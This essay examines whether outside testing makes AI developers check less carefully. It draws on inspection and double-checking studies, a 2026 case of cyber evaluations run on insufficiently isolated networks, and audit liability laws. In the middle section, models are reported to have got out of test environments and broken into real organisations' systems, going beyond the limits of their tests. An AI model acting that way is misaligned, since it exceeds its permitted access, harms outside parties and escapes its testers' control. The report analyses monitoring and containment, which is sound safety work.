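An AI developer that won't have to pay for faults missed in testing is a little like a passenger whose employer pays the fare. It has less reason to question a thin report from an outside laboratory, and the laboratory may realise this. But the drivers in the experiment were cheating, which is different from failing to look hard enough for a fault. Some may also have felt less guilty about taking money from an employer than from the passenger. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that sellers notice who will pay, but weak evidence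 about how carefully they work.

### Inspecting after a robot

None of these players had to check anyone else's work or had their own work checked afterwards. Psychologists have studied situations with such checks under the name of social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone and can happen even when no money is involved. People loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their contribution duplicates someone else's, and when they have a capable partner.

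In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), the partner was an industrial robot arm. The researchers analysed the results of 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small window over them to see any detail. This let the researchers record how much of each board participants uncovered and how long they took. Half of the participants worked alone. The others believed that the robot had already inspected their boards and marked the defects in red.

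The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves, and the robot inspected nothing. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3.

Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of the boards and sped up at the same rate, from about 19 seconds per image to 11. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had worked. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working after the robot inspected the boards in the same way but paid less attention, as airline pilots sometimes look at a cockpit display without registering that it shows the wrong setting. In an earlier robot experiment that they describe, by contrast, people working with the robot reported less effort but got as much done.

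A company that measured its evaluators by the hours they spent on a model, or by the number of tests they ran, would therefore miss a decline like the one on the circuit boards. But the evidence for that decline is fragile, because it depends on five defects and 42 people. The reported probability of such a result by chance, 2.9%, appears to come from a one-sided test. The more usual two-sided test would give about 6% or 7%, just above the conventional 5% cutoff. The researchers also inferred the lapse in attention from the missed defects rather than measuring attention directly.

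### Two people checking in turn

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) replaced the robot with a human partner. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for the letter E, hidden among similar letters and visual noise. Only one image in ten contained an E, because cancers and weapons in luggage are also rare, and people are worse at finding things they seldom find. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Everyone received €20 however well they did.

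In one experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see what the first had found. In the other, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Cymek had again scripted these marks, which were perfect for three-quarters of the session and then stopped. For the two human teams, the table gives the number of targets found out of nine. It also includes the robot experiment for comparison.

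| Arrangement | Search time per image | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Robot first, marks visible | No clear difference between groups | Alone 4.2 of 5; after the robot 3.3 |
| Person first, results hidden | No clear difference between groups | Alone 3.6 of 9; first inspector 4.5; second 4.1 |
| Person first, marks visible | Alone 7.6 seconds; first inspector 8.9; second 7.0 | Alone 3.2 of 9; first inspector 4.0; second 3.1 |

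When the results were hidden, neither inspector reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first inspectors did, but they were only slightly faster than people working alone. That slight difference could have been due to chance, as could all the differences in the number of targets found. By contrast, the people who worked after the robot missed more targets and saved no time.

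The results for first inspectors matter most for AI developers, because the theory predicts that people will check less when they know someone else will check after them. Cymek found no sign of this in either experiment. First inspectors whose marks would be visible to a partner took about 17% longer than people working alone, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. In an earlier study that Cymek describes, people looked for cracks in images of a copper component, and those who expected a second inspection did no worse than those who didn't.

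These results are evidence against the idea that people automatically become careless when they know of a second check. They are weaker evidence about whether people respond to money, because participants lost nothing when they missed a target. The second inspector therefore did not reduce the first one's expected loss in the way that an evaluator reduces a developer's. Each group also had about 20 people, so the experiments could reliably detect only large differences.

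The task may matter as well. In two earlier experiments, participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other jobs. Second inspectors who saw the results of a very reliable partner checked much less than people working alone, and they missed more faults. They didn't spend the time they saved on their other work. An evaluator with three models to test before the end of the month is probably more like these participants than like someone who has only one set of images to search.

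### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have relied on second checks for decades, often requiring two nurses to confirm a drug and its dose before giving it to a patient. The evidence that this prevents errors is thin. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review by Koyama and colleagues found that double-checking was not an effective way for nurses to reduce medication errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review with a more cautious conclusion, that there is insufficient evidence of lower error rates when two people check instead of one. Double-checking may therefore work, but researchers may not yet have tested it well enough to show this.

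One Australian hospital let a single nurse check medicines that had previously needed two. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that staff recorded four administration errors in seven months of single-checking and five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the true rate under single-checking could have been anywhere between about one-sixth and nearly four times the old rate. The hospital also counted only errors that someone noticed and reported, and more may have gone unnoticed without a second nurse checking.

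The intensive-care study also has a result that is more favourable to double-checking. Staff had double-checked 260 prescriptions for antimicrobial drugs, 11 of which had missed doses, and the researchers estimated that double-checking lowered the risk of a missed dose by 30%. But staff may double-check more often on well-run shifts with enough people, and patients on those shifts would probably miss fewer doses anyway.

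A larger problem is that nurses often skip the required second check when they have other urgent work, or don't do it independently, as Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*. A nurse may, for example, watch a colleague calculate a dose and sign off on the answer without recalculating it. Most of the studies that compared single and double checks did not establish how often the nurses had checked independently, so their results don't separate second checks that failed from those that never took place.

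AI companies could easily have the same problem. A published procedure may require evaluators to review the developer's tests, but outsiders usually can't tell whether the evaluators ran new tests or read the developer's results and found them convincing.

### Hidden results, named checkers and feedback

Hiding the first result until the second checker has finished is the simplest way to keep a second check independent, and the one with the best evidence. In both the chemical task and the mammogram task, second checkers did less work when they could see a reliable partner's results, but not when those results were hidden. It is less clear whether hiding results also helps people find more faults. At the end of Cymek's two experiments, teams had found 70% of the targets with hidden results and 67% with visible ones, a difference too small to mean much. An earlier study of real mammograms found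 a marginal advantage for hiding the first diagnosis, along with slightly more false alarms.

Hiding earlier results can also lead to more false alarms. Second inspectors who could see the marks made 0.4 false alarms over the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. An AI evaluator who knows nothing of the developer's work may likewise report a fault that the developer has already ruled out. The evaluator could instead write down a first assessment, then read the developer's results and explain any disagreement.

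Recording who did each check should help too, since people loaf less when others can identify their work. The first inspectors spent extra time on images that a partner would see, which is consistent with this, although the result was borderline and nobody in the experiment learned their partner's name. Cymek suggests making people individually accountable for the outcome but did not test this. By the same reasoning, asking one named programmer to review a colleague's code should work better than asking a whole team, where each member can leave it to someone else. The change could easily make reviews faster without making them better, so a company would need to count the faults found as well as the time taken.

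Feedback on misses has the least direct support. Cymek recommends it, again without testing it, but two of the other experiments suggest it may help. When second checkers in the copper-component study saw that their partner had found only 66% of the cracks, being told that the partner was an expert did not make them less careful. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's players spent more on prevention after suffering a loss themselves, about six cents more when they bore the whole loss and about two cents more when the group shared it. Feedback may therefore have less effect on a checker who bears little of the loss.

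AI evaluators rarely get such feedback, because a fault they missed may not surface for months, if at all. Airports address the same problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. Screeners then see threats more often, which helps them spot real ones. A developer could plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. This would also let the company measure checking effort without waiting for an accident, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

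### Is the second look still worth having?

If two people find fractions e₁ and e₂ of the faults they look for, and their chances of missing a fault are independent, the pair misses (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂). A person working alone who finds a fraction e₀ misses 1 − e₀. Suppose that both members of the pair slack off equally. They are then no better than one person working alone when each finds only

e = 1 − √(1 − e₀)

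| Faults found by one person working alone | Level at which two people are no better than one | Drop needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 44% |
| 80% | 55% | 31% |
| 95% | 78% | 18% |

It therefore takes a much smaller lapse to cancel the benefit of a second check when the checkers are good than when they are poor. Cymek's task was difficult, and participants working alone found only about 40% of the targets. Pairs found about 70%, slightly more than two independent people would be expected to find, so there was no loss from sharing the task to offset the benefit of the second check.

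The circuit-board result is less clear-cut. People who worked after the robot found 22% fewer of the unmarked defects than people working alone. The second check was still well worthwhile because the robot's accuracy did not depend on whether a person checked after it. During the robot's worst spell, it and its human partner together missed about 7% of all defects, while a person working alone missed about 20%. But two people who each find 85% of defects alone would together miss about 2% if both kept up that rate, and about 11% if both found 22% fewer. One person working alone would miss 15%, so most of the benefit of the second person would be lost.

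Cymek describes a study in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Each relied so heavily on the other that together they checked no significantly larger share of the machine's decisions than one person did alone. Two older aviation studies also found that pairs were no better than individuals at noticing autopilot failures, but the researchers did not measure effort and could only guess why.

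The liability experiments give a rough idea of what might happen when money is at stake. In the earlier example, adding evaluators who caught half of the remaining faults led the developer to cut its detection rate from 80% to 40%, and the escape probability rose from 4% to 6%. But Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's players cut back by only about a third of the predicted amount. If the developer did the same, it would still find about 67% of faults, and the escape probability would fall from the original 4% to 3.3%.

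By the tenth round, however, the players had made nearly half of the predicted cut in their spending. A developer that cut back this much would find about 61% of faults, and 3.9% of its models would be released with a fault, so the evaluators' work would bring almost no benefit. The players were still reducing their spending when the game ended.

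## When AI companies hand testing to others: interviews and the 2026 incidents

Nobody in those experiments was building or releasing an AI model. Researchers have studied how AI engineers think about responsibility mostly by interviewing them. Two useful sets of interviews predate ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and concern ordinary AI products, so they are early evidence about a different kind of work.

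### How engineers describe their own part

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports on interviews with 27 people who build AI systems, including employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers, and seven contributors to open-source projects. The interviewees consistently accepted that AI systems could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their own team.

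One interviewee had built machine translation demos from open-source parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the parts, because others had written them. He also didn't think it was his job to correct biased translations, because the next engineer would know about the problem. He believed "final responsibility" lay with the client who put the service into use.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of splitting software into parts that other programmers can use without knowing how they work inside. This lets large groups work quickly, but it also gives each programmer a point at which to stop asking questions. Concern for reputation sometimes worked against this. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers, but he still worried that flaws in the code would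 make his company look bad. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compared the pattern with Nike's early refusal to take responsibility for sweatshops on the grounds that a subcontractor ran them.

The interviews are good evidence of what engineers consider their job, but they don't measure how carefully anyone worked. An engineer can believe that the client bears final responsibility and still test thoroughly out of pride or habit. The interviews also provide no comparison with engineers whose employers do everything in-house.

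In *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied handovers between the data scientists who train models and the software engineers who build products around them. They interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations, deliberately choosing most of them from outside the largest technology companies. Teams had particular trouble agreeing on what the product needed, negotiating over training data, and fitting the finished model into the rest of the software. Most of the difficulties involved communication, documentation, engineering or planning. One eight-person team building a health product for a government client received feedback only when something went wrong.

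Nahar and colleagues recommended that teams pay more attention to these points and write down who is responsible for what. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, people knew of a possible harm and left it to others. The findings of Nahar and colleagues suggest that a fault can also get through when a handover is badly documented, because both sides can work hard and still have different ideas of what the other has done.

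Later work often repeats these findings without measuring effort. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. It cites Widder and Nafus to argue that accountability becomes diluted when several teams in an organisation share responsibility, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) relies on them for a similar point. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find where a failure began, but adds that companies can suffer reputational damage from problems that started elsewhere in the chain. That gives them some reason to check their suppliers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined the terms of service of AI coding assistants and found that suppliers make the user responsible for verifying the output. It leaves open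 for future research whether such terms make users more careful or give them a false sense of security.

### A test environment that nobody had verified

In the summer of 2026, outsiders got an unusually detailed view of one such handover. Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv formerly called Pattern Labs, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among its clients. According to ComplexDiscovery, it operated the test environments behind incidents that all three companies disclosed. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The simulated network was connected to the real one, and models reached the systems of real organisations. Isolating the network was especially important because the models ran without some of their usual safeguards.

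The division of work in Anthropic's tests was awkward because one company described a condition that another controlled. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access, while the machines were part of an environment that Irregular had built. The published accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't name anyone who confirmed the isolation before the tests began. Anthropic concedes that a careful check of every route to the internet would have helped.

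On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents, starting on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed an intrusion.

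On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about an incident involving OpenAI's models, as OpenAI (2026) reported the following week. A press report made Meta's case public, and a Meta spokesman then confirmed the report, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. So Irregular's customers learned of the fault because one of them looked for it after reading about a failure at another laboratory.

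### What the later searches found

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that sample in its accounts. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 39%.

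Irregular reports that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, even though internet access was enabled. Reading transcripts was therefore a poor way to look for this fault, because a reviewer could have carefully read a large sample and found nothing. If the connection was open throughout, one attempt to load an outside web page before the first run would have exposed it.

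The July search also missed a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, the testing nonprofit that was going to investigate the incidents.

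Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to hacking, as well as records from training. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Anthropic's Claude model then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four, although Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, presents the large scan as how the company found them. The scan gave Anthropic some assurance that there wasn't a fifth.

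The fourth case is slight evidence against the idea that a later check makes the first checker careless. Anthropic found its omission because it was preparing evidence for an outsider. Cymek's first inspectors also seemed to spend longer on images when a partner would see their marks. But Anthropic was under intense public scrutiny in August 2026, and companies may prepare less carefully for a routine review.

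### Three explanations

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between itself and its partner but also, sometimes in the same post, called it a misconfiguration. A misunderstanding arises at the handover, because the two companies have different ideas of the setup. But even if both want the same setup, one of them may configure it wrongly, which could just as easily happen inside a single company. OpenAI mentioned only a misconfiguration, in tests that were meant to be isolated.

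Anthropic also said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In September it revised part of its July explanation to put more weight on the models' own behaviour, but it still believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all its customers' disclosures refer to one issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario. Irregular had invented a company for the scenario and failed to notice that the name matched a real web domain. It had already told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The claim of a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents came from a different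 fictional scenario. All three may have shared the open internet connection, but the matching name explains only one of them.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made the related objection that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. He also noted that Irregular had given different reasons for overlooking the domain. Irregular blamed human oversight, said the domain was not widely known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test is designed. The first two reasons are compatible, since people easily overlook obscure things. The third would matter only if someone registered the domain later, and Irregular hasn't said whether that happened.

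Irregular's best defence is that the problem was hard to spot. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of testing, which involves at least thousands of simulations. A hacking test fills the logs with suspicious activity by design, so ordinary monitoring software constantly raises false alarms. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually at a late stage. Justin Elze of the consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed and told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Irregular's defence explains why nobody noticed the incidents in the logs, but not why nobody tested the connection.

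### Did outsourcing make anyone less careful?

The most suggestive evidence is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. It was closing connections on its own machines but had not made sure that its contractor's were closed. Widder and Nafus's engineers, who took responsibility mainly for their own components, might have done the same.

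But a sensible security team might have left the test machines until last no matter who ran them, because the machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. The drive had also left out Anthropic's in-house evaluations. When the company examined those in August, it found misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

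In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, all four incidents occurred in one contractor's tests, and none of similar severity turned up elsewhere. This is not a fair comparison between the contractor's tests and other work, because most of the other transcripts probably came from tasks in which nobody had told a model to break into anything. If Irregular is right about a single underlying issue, the disclosures by three companies are evidence of one mistake at one contractor, repeated wherever customers used its environment. A shared contractor can spread a fault in this way even if every customer checks as carefully as it would have alone.

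By contrast, OpenAI itself ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that staff had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the models found previously unknown flaws in software connected to it. OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of its monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

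The company also had an internal handover problem. When its leaders handled a related security incident on 5 July, they didn't know the significance of the unauthorised traffic that engineers had noticed in May. They made repairs, and the evaluations resumed. A commentary on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, treats an unlocked connection and an unknown software flaw as different governance failures, but adds that the harm looks the same to the affected companies.

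In a third case, an outside tester, the AI Security Institute, chose to give models internet access to make the test more like a real attack, but did not tell them clearly how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory then went beyond the limits of the test. Security monitoring detected this on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and the institute contained it within about an hour of detection.

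| | Irregular's tests | AI Security Institute's tests | OpenAI's in-house tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose | Blocked, but models got around the block |
| First sign of the problem | A customer's review in July | The institute's own monitoring | One OpenAI team, in late May |
| Time from first known event | About three months for the first cases found; seven for the January case | At most three days | About two weeks to the first sign; ten weeks to the link with Hugging Face |

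Outside testers were involved in both the fastest and the slowest of these cases, so the table doesn't support a simple rule about outsourcing. Three cases with different faults couldn't establish one anyway. The institute may have been quick partly because it knew the connection was open and had reason to watch it.

The cases establish that Anthropic and Irregular relied on a condition that neither had verified, but not whether Anthropic would have verified it if it had run the tests alone. To answer that, an investigator would want to know how often Anthropic's staff checked the internet connections of in-house tests in the same months, and whether they skipped that check for a contractor's tests because they assumed the contractor had done it. METR may be able to find out, because its agreement with Anthropic, which initially runs for eight weeks, gives it wide access to transcripts and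 to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

### New terms for outside tests

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them with new conditions. By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and someone must verify the configuration before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Testers must tell the model in the prompt which systems are off limits, and a monitor must be able to end the run if the model crosses those limits. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

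Irregular plans to work with customers on a clearer process for recording each exercise's setup and assumptions, and to review every evaluation again before each run. How much the shared record would help depends on which of Anthropic's two words was right. If there was a misunderstanding, writing down the setup together would probably have revealed it. But if both companies believed the connection was closed, they would have written that down and signed it, and only a test of the connection would have found the mistake.

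A joint check also has a problem seen with double-checking in hospitals, because the customer may simply accept the contractor's answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each company would miss an open connection one time in ten. If they test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 100. If the customer only reads the contractor's report, both will miss it one time in ten. Anthropic has promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its suppliers but has not said whether its own staff will repeat the suppliers' tests.

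OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping the tests. For its own tests, it has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules address the failure in May, when people who had seen a warning sign could not act on it themselves.

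None of this would help a customer whose contractor discovers a fault long after the tests are over. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes contract terms for that situation. The contractor would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the permitted targets and the model's safeguards. If the contractor later found a serious defect in an environment a customer had used, it would have to tell that customer, even if the defect appeared during someone else's test. The customer could also ask which of its past runs were affected.

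With such records, Anthropic could have asked Irregular for a list of every run that used the faulty configuration. If the records were accurate, the list would have included the January case. An entry copied from the intended settings would have shown the network as closed, which is why the records proposed in the commentary would show the access each run actually had.

These terms are one commentator's proposal, and the companies' own commitments are less specific. OpenAI has promised clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents, and Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts. Woodward told The Record that Irregular's plans had no dates, no named owners and no way for outsiders to check whether it had carried them out.

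A duty to notify every past customer would also give a contractor a reason not to look very hard for its own mistakes, since reporting one might lose it several clients. SC Media's commentary would limit the duty to serious defects in systems that the customer's runs had passed through, which would weaken this incentive but not remove it. Customers can protect themselves better if they keep their own transcripts, as Anthropic did, because they can search them without waiting for the contractor. A smaller company that buys a finished report and never sees the logs would still have to rely on the contractor's account.

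## Whether an outside approval moves legal liability

When Anthropic promised to treat the problems in Irregular's tests as its own responsibility, it meant repairing them. If one of the affected organisations had sued, the law and the two companies' contract would have determined who paid. Law and contract also determine who is liable after an outside auditor approves a model. The developer may feel that the auditor now shares the blame, but if courts would still make the developer pay for everything, its share of the liability hasn't changed.

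### What an approval can do in court

Suppose an outside body approves an AI model before release, and a fault in the model later causes a loss of 100. Without the approval, courts would make the developer pay in 80% of such cases, so its retained share would be 80%. The approval may have no legal effect, in which case the retained share stays at 80%.

The approval may instead count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is harder if a competent outsider found nothing wrong. If the developer loses only 60% of the cases it would have lost without the approval, it retains 60% of the liability.

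Lawmakers can also turn approval into a defence. If the defence is complete, proof of approval ends the case, and the developer retains no share of the liability for those claims. A rebuttable presumption is weaker because the court assumes that the developer took care only until the victim proves otherwise, though much of the proof is likely to be in the developer's own test records. American law treats the Food and Drug Administration's approvals of devices and drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the agency's approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug whose label the agency had approved.

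Finally, the approver may have to pay. If the court makes the developer pay 50 of the 80 and the approver 30, the developer's retained share falls to 50%, but victims receive no more than before. If the approver pays only what a bankrupt developer can't, the developer's share doesn't change, and the approver has a reason to check more carefully.

In the earlier model, developers check less when their retained share is lower. Negligence law complicates this because developers can reduce what they pay by being careful. Suppose careful developers lose 20% of their cases and careless ones lose 80%, so carelessness adds 60 percentage points to the chance of paying. If auditors approve everyone and courts give the approval weight, those figures might fall to 10% and 40%, which halves the penalty for carelessness to 30 points. If auditors approve only careful developers, the figures might be 10%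 and 80%, which raises the penalty to 70 points. Approval that counts as evidence can therefore make developers check more, as long as careless developers have trouble getting it.

### California drops the legal shield

The March 2025 draft of SB 813, a California bill on AI audits, would have let private organisations certify AI models. A company could then have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the model was certified at the time, unless the company's misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, noted that this would protect business customers as well as developers. It gave the example of a firm that buys a certified self-driving application, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover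 nothing from the firm or the developer.

The committee also expected the defence to discourage checking. Customers would have a reason not to examine a certified model, because knowing about a danger might make any resulting harm look intentional. Developers would have little reason to do more than the certificate required, and certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

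The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists neither protection in its summary of the June 2026 version, and the law the governor signed on 9 September contains neither.

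Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors called independent verification organisations, but no developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it is only evidence of care. Because the wording does not depend on the audit's result, a developer could cite an audit that went badly, although the victim's lawyers would presumably then cite what the auditor found.

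The clause may not change much. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 draft, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good independent standards. Courts also won't have such an audit to consider for some time. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, but the agency has until the start of 2028 to write the criteria for designating auditors.

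The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only state-registered auditors may audit the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no defence for a developer that passes an audit. Auditors must sign their reports, keep the supporting documents for ten years, and list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, along with any important gaps in their access. A victim's lawyer could use this list to show which faults a clean report could not have ruled out.

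An auditor who breaks these rules can lose its place on the register, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general. Neither California law creates or rules out a right for victims to sue an auditor who checked carelessly. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, several technology trade groups had called for a firmer framework, in which auditors would face legal consequences for misconduct or negligence.

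### A compulsory audit in Illinois

From 2028, an Illinois law will require developers that make the most powerful AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

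Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks a developer's compliance but does not approve its models. Each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The audit report must describe whether the company has substantially complied and assess its internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff enough power. A company with an undemanding framework could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model.

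Passing the audit doesn't protect a developer from victims' claims, because the Act leaves existing legal duties and remedies in place. The Act also gives victims no new right to sue over a violation. But the developer must publish the audit report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days, and either side in an ordinary negligence case might try to use the report as evidence.

A state agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement or to correct a false one. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's larger penalties, which cover failures such as skipping the audit. Those penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small compared with the harm the Act is meant to prevent, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. But the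 state can impose a penalty before anyone gets hurt. An almost certain $1 million penalty could also influence a company as much as a lawsuit with a one-in-1,000 chance of costing it $1 billion, since the expected cost is about the same.

### Certification and the supply chain in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells an AI system for certain high-risk uses, though these rules don't apply yet. The assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, the developer will do the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and AI in many medical devices will need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products. General-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT don't need such approval.

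The developer signs a declaration of conformity, and thereby takes responsibility for compliance, no matter who performs the check. A developer that follows official European standards is presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements, but this presumption is no defence to a claim for damages. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless the state covers them, so European lawmakers evidently expected that people might sue these bodies.

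The Act also transfers the developer's duties to a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. The original developer must still cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. These rules determine who answers to the regulator, but a court hearing a victim's claim could still find that the original developer caused the harm.

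Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest general-purpose models, with some exceptions. These evaluators supply evidence to the board members and executives the company has made responsible, but don't take over their duties. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act, but isn't conclusive proof. It therefore carries much the same weight with EU regulators as an audit does in a California court.

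| Law | Outside check | Effect on the developer's liability to victims | Consequences for a careless checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Voluntary audit by a designated organisation | Evidence, but not conclusive | Possible loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Audits by registered auditors only, from 2029 | None stated | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |
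| Illinois Act | Compulsory annual audit, from 2028 | None stated; existing claims continue | None stated |
| EU AI Act | Notified body for some high-risk systems | None stated | Possible loss of authorisation; national law decides on damages |

### The certifier that never read the invoices

The best-known European case about a certifier's liability concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as the notified body to audit its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

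French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone.

The German court hearing her case asked the EU's highest court whether a notified body had a general duty to examine the devices, read the manufacturer's business records or arrive unannounced. It also asked whether, if there was no general duty, the body had to do these things when there was due cause (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*).

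On 16 February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do any of these things. A notified body could decide how to carry out its work but had to act with all due diligence, as Bristows' *Case analysis Elisabeth Schmitt v TUV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* explains. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take every necessary step to find out whether it did. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left each country's law to determine when a careless body must pay patients compensation.

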